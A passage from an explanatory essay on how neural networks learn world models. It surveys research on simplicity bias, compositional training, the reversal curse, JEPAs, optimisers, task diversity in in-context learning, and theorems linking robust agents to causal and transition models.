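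Φ(x) = T(z)

where T is some simple change, such as listing the variables in another order. Without further assumptions this is impossible to guarantee, because one can always scramble the hidden variables into others that explain the observations equally well.

To measure simplicity, Zhang and colleagues write every variable as a string of values that are each +1 or −1. Any function of such values is a sum of products. The larger of two values, for example, is

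max(x₁, x₂) = ½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂

The degree of a function is the number of variables in its longest product, which is two here. The learner in the theorem always picks the solution with the lowest total degree. It can solve each task directly from the observations, or first compute a code and then solve the task from that code. In the second case, the total includes the degrees of both stages.

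For a single task, the direct solution is never more complex than one that uses a code. Zhang's essay compares this to someone who only has to solve x³ = a and takes cube roots without learning the general formula for cubic equations. With many tasks, the learner can learn the code once and reuse it. Sharing a code makes the overall solution simpler once the total reduction in degree across all tasks exceeds d², where d is the number of hidden variables, so for ten variables the reduction must exceed 100.

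A code shared across tasks need not consist of the true hidden variables, however. If the tasks are an even sample of all possible functions of those variables, every code that preserves the information allows equally simple solutions on average. Zhang and colleagues prove that if simple functions of the true variables appear even slightly more often than in an even sample, then as the number of tasks grows without limit, the code that allows the simplest solutions on average consists of the true variables, up to their order and sign. They also prove that learning the true variables can help out of distribution. When training covers only cases in which few of the variables are −1 and testing covers all cases, on some tasks a solution built on the true variables makes no errors, while the simplest direct solution does worse than always answering zero.

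The result depends on architecture, because the functions a network's units compute determine what counts as simple. The common ReLU unit passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. A network of these units computes a function made of straight segments, so it can fit the curve x² closely over the training range but continues in a straight line beyond it. Zhang and colleagues replaced half of the units with ones that compute x or x², and the networks extrapolated polynomials much better. They made the same change in a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) that predicted the paths of thrown and colliding objects. Both versions had almost no training error, but the modified one made smaller errors for speeds and sizes outside the training range.

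The theorem describes an ideal learner that always finds the solution of lowest degree, which gradient descent may not do. It also requires a few tasks whose answer is simply a hidden variable, and the experiments are small. Still, it gives some mathematical support to both sides. Large-scale pretraining trains a model on many tasks, which Huh and colleagues gave as a reason for convergence, but whether this works depends on how the architecture matches the world.

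### The same data with two objectives

In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) tested the effect of the objective on its own. They kept the training paths fixed and changed only the input the network gets for each prediction. They built artificial worlds from states and actions. Their introductory example has four states, 0 to 3, which can be pictured as facing north, east, south and west. The action R turns right and adds 1 to the state, L turns left and subtracts 1, and the count wraps round between 3 and 0. Two rules hold in every state: L undoes R, and four turns in the same direction lead back to the start. Someone who knows that L undoes R, and has seen L lead from 2 to 1, can infer that R leads from 1 to 2.

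The main experiments used worlds with 1,024 states and random actions that obeyed a chosen rule. Networks trained on 95% of the transitions. Each of the remaining 5% followed from the training transitions and the rule, so a network could get them right only by learning the rule and applying it. For a path that starts at 0 and turns right twice, the two training methods were:

- next-state training: the network sees "0, R" and predicts 1, then sees "0, R, 1, R" and predicts 2;
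- compositional training: the network sees "0, R" and predicts 1, then sees "0, R, R" and predicts 2.

Both methods use the same paths and correct answers. With next-state training, the network can make the last prediction by looking up "1, R" and ignoring everything before it. With compositional training, it has to work out the intermediate state itself and keep it in a form it can apply another action to.

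Detkov and Thomson compared next-state training with compositional training in transformers, two kinds of recurrent network and a state-space model. All of them fitted the training transitions. After next-state training, they did no better than chance on held-out transitions for inverse rules (one action undoes another), commutative rules (the order of two actions does not matter) and composition rules (one action equals two others in a row, as a grandparent is a parent's parent). After compositional training, their accuracy averaged 96%.

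| Test on unseen transitions | Next-state training | Compositional training |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse, commutative and composition rules | chance | 96% |
| Periodic rules | chance | chance |
| Simulated house: undoing a step | 50% | 83% |
| Simulated house: steps in either order | 51% | 93% |
| Language models: inverse relations | about 1% | 45% |
| Language models: composed relations | about 1% | 73% |

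In 64% of the wrong answers after next-state training, the network gave the result of a different action from the same state, as if the two actions were identical. The training data contradicted this almost everywhere. Treating the actions as identical was the simplest available rule, and next-state training worked only in worlds where two actions really were identical.

Detkov and Thomson increased a transformer from 0.33 million to 5.6 million parameters, the world from 1,024 to 8,192 states and the training time from 15,000 to 300,000 steps, but accuracy on held-out inverse transitions never rose above 0.4%. Compositional training in the largest world reached 97% with half the maximum number of steps. In the standard inverse world, compositional training also produced a delay like grokking. The transformer predicted every training transition correctly after 1,200 steps but needed about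 16,000 to get half of the held-out ones right.

Compositional training failed on every periodic rule, in which repeating an action three, four or five times returns to the start, even when the training paths were long enough to contain the whole loop. It also needs many examples. In a composition world, accuracy on held-out transitions was 2% when 31 training transitions illustrated the rule, 24% with 256 and 93% with 922. More data helped a great deal, but only under the compositional objective.

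Accuracy also fell when an answer took more than one round of inference. Suppose that in a commutative world F (forward) leads from 1 to 0, and R (right) leads from 0 to 2 and from 1 to 3. Going forward and then right from 1 must end in the same place as going right and then forward, so F leads from 3 to 2. Inferring this takes one round if all three premises were in the training data, and two if the network first has to infer one of them. Networks trained on paths of two actions got 95% of one-round transitions right, 49% of two-round ones, 15% of three-round ones and 5% of four-round ones. Training on paths of four actions raised two-round accuracy to 95%, but accuracy on the deepest inferences levelled off at about 20%.

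For a more realistic test, Detkov and Thomson used a simulated house in which an agent steps left, right, forward or back and the network predicts what the agent will see. The geometric rules held only about 80% of the time because the agent sometimes collided with furniture, and the test used places away from collisions. Next-state training scored 50% and 51%, not far above the 41% and 44% achieved by simply shifting the pixels of the current image. When the networks had to predict a numbered state, so that visual similarity could no longer help, next-state training fell to chance and compositional training reached 94% and 98%.

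Detkov and Thomson started with pretrained language models of 270 million to 4 billion parameters and trained them further on relations among 512 renamed people. One version of the training sentences named the person in the middle ("Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera"), and the other left that person out ("Dana's parent's parent is Vera"). The shorter phrasing comes close to stating that Vera is Dana's grandparent, which probably explains some of the 73%. In an abstract world, removing the paths that helped in this way lowered accuracy from 92% to 50%, still far above the zero accuracy with next-state training.

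The models did not learn from either phrasing to infer a child from a parent. A parent may have several children, so the reverse question has no single answer. In artificial family trees, accuracy was 99% when every parent had exactly one child, 63% when one parent in ten had a second child, and at most 3% when at least three-quarters did. This seriously limits the method, because many everyday relations also link one thing to several others.

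### The reversal curse

Language models show a version of this failure called the reversal curse. A model that learns "Alice's husband is Bob" during training often cannot complete "Bob's wife is". In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) trace this to gradient descent. They analyse a one-layer transformer that stores facts in a table of weights, with one weight for each pairing of a name in the question with a name in the answer. Many tables fit the training facts, and gradient descent tends towards the one with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that is low when a few patterns can generate the whole table.

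A simplified table for one couple shows the effect. Learning that Alice's husband is Bob requires a weight of 1 from Alice to Bob. The table's norm is then 1 if the weight from Bob to Alice is 0, and 2 if that weight is also 1. Training favors the smaller norm, so the model can't answer the reverse question. Training sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", and the same for Bob, add no information about the marriage, but they require a weight of 1 from each name to itself. With these weights, the norm is 2.24 if the weight from Bob to Alice is 0 and only 2 if it is 1, because four equal entries form a single pattern. The same preference for a smaller norm that caused the curse now leads the model to learn the reverse link. In a pretrained model with a billion parameters, such sentences raised accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to 50%.

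Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, attribute the difficulty to how networks represent people and things. Ordinary transformers learned to reverse relations well when each person had a single unique symbol, but did worse when they had to read and write names made of several tokens. Wang and Sun suggest two causes. The network may represent Bob differently in a question than in an answer, so that what it learns about one representation does not carry over to the other. Names that share tokens also activate some of the same units, so a gradient step that updates the representation of one person partly changes that of another.

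Compositional training may work because it addresses the inconsistency. A network that has to apply a second action to its own prediction must represent a state the same way whether that state is an answer or a starting point.

### Fractured representations

A network might give the right output for every possible input and still represent its world badly. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem "fractured entangled representation". A representation is fractured when the network handles one concept with several unconnected mechanisms, and entangled when things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing a person's hair colour also changes the trees in the background.

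Kumar and colleagues draw their evidence from small networks that each produce one picture. The network receives a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. Running the network on every position produces the whole picture, and recording a single unit at every position produces a picture of what that unit does. Picbreeder, an old website, let visitors breed such networks by repeatedly choosing the images they liked, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network to an equivalent layered form, gave that architecture new random weights and trained it with gradient descent to draw the same picture, and the result looked identical.

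The two networks were very different inside. Symmetry appeared early in the bred network and persisted through its layers, with separate units for features such as the mouth and eyes. The trained network was a patchwork that became symmetrical only at the final layer. Varying one weight at a time confirmed the difference. Changing some weights in the bred network opened the mouth or closed an eye, whereas changing any weight in the trained network distorted the skull in a meaningless way.

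Kumar and colleagues think the order of learning explains the difference. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical before they looked like faces, so later features built on that symmetry. Gradient descent trained directly on the finished skull and learned the left and right halves separately. In a world model, this separation would become a problem when the network has to change. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that networks with orderly internal structure forget less when training alternates between variants of a picture. One variant, a skull with an X, was designed to clash with that structure, and both kinds of network were expected to forget on it.

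Later work suggests that gradient descent is only part of the cause. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that gradient descent can produce more orderly networks if the number of layers and the wiring suit the picture. The researchers repeatedly removed units that duplicated others and retrained the rest, which in one case cut 5,477 weights to 343. To score a network, they altered its weights one at a time and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed the same object. Networks cut to the same size by three standard methods scored zero, while theirs scored above zero on all three test pictures. The extra objective that Sheppard and colleagues used to speed up grokking also made picture-drawing networks more regular.

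It is harder to say how much human choice contributed. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated the Picbreeder process with vision-language models choosing the images. The resulting skull network was much less fractured than the one trained by gradient descent, but it had no separate controls for the mouth and eyes. The comparison also involved a different search algorithm and a different skull.

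### Predicting codes instead of pixels

Yann LeCun proposes changing what the network predicts. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to build world models at a start-up called AMI, and that he regards large language models as a dead end. He argues that a network that must predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on details that do not matter, such as the exact movement of each leaf on a tree. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), an encoder turns each image into a short code, and a predictor estimates the next image's code from the current code and the action. The encoder can leave out unpredictable details.

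This freedom has a drawback, which is that an encoder that gives every image the same code makes prediction perfect and useless. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, prevent this with a second term in the objective:

loss = (predicted code − actual code)² + λ × (distance of the codes from a Gaussian distribution)

Identical codes cannot form a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, so the second term forces the codes apart. Its weight, λ, is normally 0.1. To plan, the system runs many sequences of actions through the predictor and picks the one whose final code is closest to the code of a goal image. The model has 15 million parameters and trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours. It plans up to 48 times faster than systems based on large pretrained vision networks, with comparable success on several control tasks.

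Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved when a closely related objective recovers the hidden variables. In their simplest world, each variable follows a Gaussian distribution, and its values at successive moments have a correlation of ρ, which is between 0 and 1. Any number in the network's code is a mixture of a linear function of the variables, a quadratic one and so on, in shares w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on that add up to 1. The correlation between successive values of that number is

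w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + … ≤ ρ

With ρ = 0.9, a purely linear code has a correlation of 0.9, while one that is half quadratic has a correlation of only 0.855. Training for codes that change as little as possible therefore removes every non-linear distortion and recovers the true variables, up to a rotation or reflection.

Klindt and colleagues also proved that, within a broad class of worlds, this guarantee holds only if the hidden variables are Gaussian. Many are not, such as whether a door is open or shut. A rotation also leaves each number in the code a blend of several variables, which *DSReg* (2026) tries to correct. Even with a provably good objective, the method can fail if its training data are too narrow. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026), it recovered the joint angles of a simulated robot arm almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.95, when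 the data covered all positions evenly, but R² never exceeded 0.5 when the data came from an arm pursuing goals.

*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trained the encoder, the predictor and the choice of actions together. Compared with earlier JEPAs, the success rate rose from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks that involve a lot of physical contact and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks. The gain came from several changes at once, so it is weak evidence of how much predicting codes helps on its own. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites more direct evidence from a probing study, which found that predicting the future, rather than reconstructing the input, makes the codes of video models informative about actions.

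JEPAs do not automatically solve the problem that Detkov and Thomson identified. LeWorldModel is a JEPA, but its predictor receives the true current code at each training step, so its objective is a form of next-state training.

### The choice of optimiser

Researchers have usually compared optimisers by speed. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025), Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues argue that optimisers also determine what kind of solution a network reaches, and that developers should choose them to get the kind of solution they want, as they do with architectures.

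Much of the recent evidence concerns Muon, an optimiser that has begun to replace the older default, Adam. Muon adjusts each table of weights as a whole and makes the update about equally large in every direction. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows that this removes simplicity bias, the preference for simple solutions. Plain gradient descent learns features one at a time, strongest first, as in the example with two weights, but Muon learns them all at the same rate. This had disadvantages in experiments with a small transformer.

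Losing the preference for the strongest feature might also be useful, since that feature may be a shortcut. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) favours Muon, and Do and colleagues found that Muon produced better-organised picture networks than Adam. But results vary with the task. In *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026), Muon did better than Adam at recognising three-dimensional shapes, including corrupted ones, with all three architectures tested. It did about as well as Adam on one molecular dataset and worse on another. The optimiser clearly affects what a network learns, but no optimiser is yet known to give better world models in general.

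### Does the problem persist at scale?

Defenders of scaling can reply that most of this evidence comes from tiny networks in artificial worlds. Detkov and Thomson's largest abstract-world model had about 10 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than Chinchilla. A network that draws one skull learns from a single picture, and Kumar and colleagues accept that training on a great many skulls might lead it to discover symmetry. They also describe how GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but answered wrongly when the same numbers referred to chickens, ducks and geese, while GPT-4 got both right. They point out that GPT-4 may have learned a unified method of counting, or it may have separate methods that cover more cases.

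In the GPT-4o examples, the model could replace chosen numbers in a list but not chosen words in a sentence. Each example was tried only three times, and the model is now old. Inconsistent answers are also weak evidence about a network's internal structure, since it may fail at one version of a task for other reasons. The evidence from board games and arithmetic is more direct, because researchers looked inside the networks and found collections of narrow rules. Experiments on planetary orbits support the same conclusion.

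At larger scale, the best evidence that method matters comes from the reversal and family-relation experiments, on models of up to 4 billion parameters. Both changed the wording of the extra training text, not the model, so they could equally count as evidence about data. Ordinary text already states many facts in both directions and often skips intermediate steps, so a model trained on enough of it may get some of the benefit without any change of method. JEPAs have also grown beyond toy problems. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) learned from internet video and then from only 62 hours of robot recordings, and could then plan how a robot arm should grasp and move objects in places it had not seen. This shows that the approach can scale, but a fair comparison would also need a pixel-predicting model trained with the same data and compute.

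## The case that the breadth of experience sets the limit

V-JEPA 2 learned first from a large, varied collection of internet video and then from a small amount of robot data. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* recommends this order for world models in general, arguing that the variety of the training data limits how well they can generalise.

The internet holds hundreds of billions of images, videos and texts, and according to the roadmap, no collection of data from robots or body-worn sensors is likely to match that variety in the foreseeable future. Ordinary video also contains a great deal of unlabelled physics: objects continue to exist when hidden, solid bodies keep their shape, and one event leads to another. The roadmap therefore proposes training first on web video, then on a smaller set filtered or synthesised for particular robot actions, and finally on a small set of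 real robot recordings.

The roadmap cites Hoffmann and colleagues to support its claim that the breadth of experience sets the limit. Their scaling law is weak support because it accounts for the number of training tokens, not their variety. Testing the claim requires experiments that change the variety of the data while keeping the amount fixed.

### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, ran such an experiment, and much later work builds on it. Each task in it is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. A transformer receives up to 16 examples from one task, each consisting of an input x and an output

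y = w · x + noise

and has to predict each output from the examples before it. To do this well it must infer w from its input while its parameters stay fixed, an ability called in-context learning. The hidden list resembles an unseen property of an environment, such as how slippery a road is, which a driver has to work out from how the car responds.

The researchers varied M, the number of different tasks in the training data, from a few to about a million. In the basic comparison, the network always trained on 128 million sequences, so a larger M meant fewer sequences per task.

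Two ideal predictors serve as reference points. A memorising predictor knows the M training tasks, weighs each by how well it fits the examples, and averages them. A general predictor, ridge regression, assumes only that the hidden numbers come from a bell curve. For a task with a single hidden number, its estimate is

w ≈ (sum of x × y) / (sum of x² + noise variance)

Suppose the training tasks had slopes of 0.5 and 1, and a new task has a slope of −1. The examples are (1, −1) and (2, −2), and the noise variance is 0.25. The memorising predictor estimates a slope of 0.5, the closest one in its training tasks, and predicts 1.5 for x = 3. Ridge regression estimates a slope of −5 / 5.25 = −0.95 and predicts −2.86, close to the true value of −3.

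With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising predictor. It did as well as possible on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks it behaved more like ridge regression, and with 32,768 it solved new tasks about as well as ridge regression.

Raventós and colleagues also trained on more sequences per task while keeping the number of tasks fixed. With between about 2¹⁰ and 2¹⁴ tasks, the extra data made the network more like the memorising predictor and worse at new tasks. With 2¹⁵ or more tasks, it made the network more like ridge regression. The threshold therefore lies between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, and more sequences per task help with new tasks only above it.

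The threshold rises slowly as tasks become more complicated. It was roughly 2¹⁴ tasks for lists of 8 numbers, 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32, although the number of possible lists grows exponentially with their length. So a network can learn a general method from a tiny sample of the possible tasks.

### Which tasks, and for how long?

The number of tasks is only one measure of breadth, because a thousand tasks may all be similar. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied how different the tasks were. Each task's hidden list of ten numbers was treated as a vector of fixed length, so each task was a point on a sphere in ten-dimensional space. Training tasks came only from a cap around one pole. The angle from the pole to the edge of the cap measured the breadth of the data, with 180 degrees covering the whole sphere.

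Networks trained on caps of less than about 120 degrees did well only on tasks inside the cap. Those trained on larger caps did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole, where they had no training tasks. However, a 120-degree cap covers 94% of the surface of a ten-dimensional sphere, so only 6% of the surface lay outside it. When the researchers added noise to the outputs, the transition moved to about 135 degrees, where the cap covers over 99% of the surface. But networks trained on a 45-degree cap, which covers less than 1% of the surface, showed some ability outside it, which the best possible predictor for their training tasks would not have.

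Goddard and colleagues then varied the number of tasks and the size of the cap together. Networks trained on few tasks memorised them and failed on everything else. Those trained on many tasks from a small cap handled new tasks only from that cap. Networks generalised to the whole sphere when the tasks were both numerous and varied. Similar transitions appeared when the functions were non-linear.

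The memorising predictor has a lower error on the training tasks, so it is puzzling that a network would learn the general method at all. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains this as a trade-off between error and complexity. The memorising predictor's list of tasks gets longer as tasks are added, while the general rule stays the same length. Its advantage in error also shrinks, because a large sample of tasks resembles the full range. A learner that prefers simple solutions therefore switches to the general rule when the data are varied enough.

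The same account explains why some networks learn the general rule and later lose it. Longer training gives more weight to small differences in error, and these favour memorising. Wurgaft and colleagues saw networks lose the rule at intermediate levels of diversity in three settings: regression, classification, and estimating the mix of balls in an urn. The time before networks lost the rule grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks. If this account is right, the diversity threshold should depend on how long training lasts. Raventós and colleagues trained a small network for four times as long and found no change in its threshold, but the network may lose the rule only after even longer training.

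*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that the threshold persists when the training tasks have internal structure, and that its position does not depend on which tasks the test uses. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) reviews evidence that task variety also speeds up learning. Networks trained on several types of function at once spend less time on the early plateau, where the loss barely falls, than networks trained on each type alone.

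All these tasks are far simpler than driving or conversation. Raventós and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to divide ordinary text into tasks or measure its diversity, so there is no estimate of where a language or video model stands relative to such a threshold. Real environments also present new combinations of familiar elements, which need separate experiments.

### The era of experience

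The researchers in these experiments could generate as many tasks as they liked, but developers of language models depend largely on what people have written and recorded. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that human data good enough to improve a strong system is running out. They want most future data to come from an agent's own actions and their consequences. A strong agent soon outgrows any fixed collection of data, but data from its own experience can improve as the agent does.

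Silver and Sutton also argue that a system trained on human thinking can inherit errors that everyone shares. A system trained to reason like people of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by making predictions, running experiments and revising their ideas. Silver and Sutton call a system that doesn't test its ideas this way an "echo chamber" of human knowledge. They propose that agents build world models that predict the effects of their actions, and correct the models whenever a prediction fails. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports that Sutton illustrates this kind of learning with a video of an infant crawling around and examining toys.

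Silver and Sutton extend the argument to rewards. When a human rater judges a health assistant's advice before anyone has followed it, the assistant cannot discover good advice that the rater underestimates. A reward based on the user's later heart rate or sleep would measure the advice's effects.

Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The example also supports the view that computing power sets the limit, since AlphaProof used computation to generate data. It could also check every attempt without error and with little computation, much as AlphaZero had the exact rules of chess. Silver and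 Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents of this type did not move from simulations to open-ended problems, but they expect agents that use computers and scientific instruments to do so.

The data an agent collects for itself can be narrow. In the robot-arm experiment that Tech Times described, data from an arm pursuing goals produced a much worse model than data that covered all positions evenly. An agent that always takes the action it currently estimates to be best will rarely reach the situations that would correct its model, so it also needs an incentive to explore.

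### Why watching differs from acting

The roadmap relies mainly on recordings of the world, while Silver and Sutton want agents to act in it. Acting can give an agent information that it couldn't get from any number of recordings.

Suppose a camera records a pump and a panel light in a factory for a year. Each is on half the time, and they match 90% of the time. The pump may drive the light through a slightly faulty sensor, or the light's circuit may drive the pump through a slightly faulty relay. Both explanations fit the recording equally well, but they predict different results when someone intervenes.

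| | Pump drives light | Light's circuit drives pump |
|---|---|---|
| Both on | 45% | 45% |
| Both off | 45% | 45% |
| Only one on | 10% | 10% |
| Pump runs after someone switches the light on | 50% | 90% |
| Light is on after someone starts the pump | 90% | 50% |

In the notation of causal inference, the recording gives P(pump | light), the probability that the pump runs when the light happens to be on. Planning requires P(pump | do(light)), the probability that the pump runs when someone turns the light on. A network trained to predict the recording can reach the lowest possible error with either explanation, and using a larger network or a longer recording will not show which is right.

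The causal hierarchy theorem, which Elias Bareinboim and colleagues published in 2022, shows that even complete knowledge of what one would observe is almost never enough to answer every question about interventions (summarised in Richens and Everitt, 2024, *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*).

Recordings can still help to identify causes despite the theorem. Extra assumptions can settle the direction of cause and effect, and a video may show that the pump always starts a moment before the light. Recordings of people also contain interventions, since people switch things on and off. Varied data can partly replace interventions. In a second factory, the pump might run 80% of the time because the factory uses more water. If the pump drives the light, the light is still on for 90% of the pump's running time. If the light's circuit drives the pump and is on more often, the light is on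 for 98% of that time. A camera in each factory could therefore distinguish the two wirings, provided that only the frequency of the cause differs between the factories. Richens and Everitt note that data from a changed environment can reveal the direction of cause and effect in this way, which is an argument for broad data even when nobody can experiment.

### Robust decisions require a causal model

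Richens and Everitt proved that a system cannot make good decisions across a wide enough range of conditions unless it knows what causes what.

In their setting, an agent receives some information about its environment, makes one decision and gets a payoff. Its regret, δ, is the difference between the best achievable average payoff and its own. The environment can change through local interventions, such as fixing a variable at some value, shifting it or adding noise to it, and through random mixtures of these. The agent is told which change has occurred, which makes the task easier.

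If the agent has zero regret after every such change, its decisions alone are enough to reconstruct the causal structure and probabilities of everything that affects the payoff. This holds for almost all environments, except some that are finely balanced. If the regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. They also proved the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

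The factory shows how the reconstruction works. An agent wins one point for guessing correctly whether the pump is running. With probability q someone forces the pump off, and otherwise someone switches the light on. Let r be the unknown probability that the pump runs after someone switches the light on. The pump then runs with probability r(1 − q), so the best guess changes from "running" to "off" when

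r(1 − q) = ½, or r = 1 / (2(1 − q))

If a perfect agent changes its guess at q = 0.444, r is 0.9 and the light's circuit drives the pump. If it already stops favouring "running" at q = 0, r is 0.5. An agent with a regret of up to 0.05 may change its guess a little early or late, between q = 0.417 and q = 0.472, so r could be between 0.86 and 0.95.

A network cannot get this information from training data that fit both wirings equally well. It may still arrive at the correct one if its inductive bias happens to favour it, but no method can guarantee good decisions in both factories. This supports the breadth view more strongly than the threshold experiments do, because neither more compute nor a better objective can supply information that the data lack.

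The theorem requires good decisions after interventions on every relevant variable, which no real system can be expected to make. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that handles fewer interventions to have learned only part of the causal structure. Their proof also assumes that the decision does not affect the environment, which is true of diagnosing a patient from a scan but not of driving a car. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) report in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

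### Long-range goals require a model of transitions

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues keep the environment the same and vary the agent's goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as finding an engineer and then reporting a fault, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible.

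From the choices of such an agent one can calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method is to offer the agent choices between bets. Suppose a door opens with probability 0.3 each time a robot pushes it. With its first action, the robot commits to one of two goals for its next 50 pushes, either that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. A good agent chooses "more than k" when k is 5 and "at most k" when k is 25, switching near k = 15. Dividing 15 by 50 recovers the probability of 0.3. Each push adds two sub-goals, the attempt and the required outcome, and the commitment adds one, so this goal has a depth of 101.

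The table gives the largest possible error for an agent with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, and the depth at which the bound falls to a tenth of the probability.

| True probability P | Largest error at depth 101 | Error relative to P | Depth for an error of P/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 15% | about 220 |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 45% | about 2,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 148% | about 22,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 471% | about 222,000 |

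For an event with a probability of 0.01, the permitted error exceeds the probability, so an agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the theorem's standard of competence. Broad competence therefore guarantees an accurate model of common transitions but not of rare ones. This is similar to the conclusion about storage, that a network with limited room does best to leave out rare facts. According to the roadmap, the most important events, such as dangerous failures, may also never appear in a fixed set of training data.

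Agents that optimize only for the next step are a special case. Richens and colleagues proved that even when such an agent is optimal, its choices may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. The agent needs only to identify the action most likely to reach the goal immediately, so it makes the same choice whether two actions succeed 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10%. It may still have a world model, but its success is not evidence of one. The result does not apply to a network trained to predict the next state, because that network outputs its probabilities directly.

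An agent needs to know more to handle a variety of environments than to pursue a variety of goals in one environment. If a pump and a light in the agent's factory always change at the same time, and the agent has no action that sets just one of them, the transition probabilities are the same whether the pump drives the light or the light drives the pump. The agent can then pursue any goal in that factory without knowing which device drives the other, but it needs to know once somebody disconnects the light.

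### How far the theorems reach

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent observes the whole state of its environment, that the transition probabilities never change and that every state can be reached from every other. Real environments break all three assumptions. A driver cannot see around corners, machines wear out, and some accidents are irreversible. The proof needs the third assumption because it depends on repeating the same action many times, and a driver cannot try again with a wrecked car.

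The theorem also requires a limit on the failure rate for every goal. Richens and colleagues tested agents without this limit in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the goal depth n that agents could handle increased. The agents improved because they trained on longer records of random behaviour in a single environment, so the experiment shows the value of depth of experience as much as breadth.

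*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two restrictions from the original theorem. One was that the agent must always act the same way in the same circumstances. The new proof allows random choices, provided that the failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between two incompatible bets achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, so at higher failure rates an agent's choices may reveal nothing. The new guarantee is also weaker. For goals of depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the largest error rises from 0.075 to 0.12 when P = 0.5, and from 0.015 to 0.049 when P = 0.01.

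Cifuentes also extends the result to agents that see only part of the environment's state. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states. After choosing its bet, the agent can move at random and may succeed without ever knowing it. If goals refer only to what the agent can observe, it can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. A time limit might also invalidate the result, since moving at random is slow. The extension therefore gives little assurance about a robot whose observations and rewards both come from camera images.

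Another result in the same paper needs far fewer goals. It uses bets between just two sequences, such as "the door opens on each of the next r pushes" and "the door stays shut on each of the next s pushes". For an agent that makes no random choices, these bets recover the probabilities with an error that shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, faster than the original 1/√n.

Yamin and colleagues drop the assumption that the agent knows which environment it is in. Suppose it has to work in both factories, which look identical, and a task requires it to flip the light switch in one and leave it alone in the other. It can succeed in both only if its memory of earlier events differs between them when it reaches the switch. The less reward it loses, the more its memories must differ. If its average shortfall is a tenth of what it would lose by choosing wrongly, allowing for the chance of reaching the switch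 and any discounting of later rewards, the two distributions of memory states can overlap by at most 20%.

This requirement applies only where the environments call for different actions. If the same actions work in both factories, the agent doesn't need to distinguish them, even if their wiring is very different. Yamin and colleagues prove that one can recover the transition probabilities from memory only under the stronger condition that the memory contains enough information to predict success at a range of one-step test goals. A broadly competent agent's model may therefore be accurate about what affects its decisions and vague about everything else.

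These theorems show that an agent that does well under many conditions must have learned certain facts, but not that training under many conditions will teach it those facts. Richens and colleagues also point out that the model is implicit in the agent's behaviour, which doesn't prove that the agent uses a model to plan. They conclude that where nobody can learn the dynamics in advance, an agent will have to do some of its learning while it acts, and it can't do that faster than the environment responds.

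### Does breadth need a suitable learner?

One objection is that varied data do not help a learner that cannot use them. The constant pendulum formula stayed inaccurate even after training on wide swings. Next-state training left Detkov and Thomson's networks unable to infer the few transitions missing from their data.

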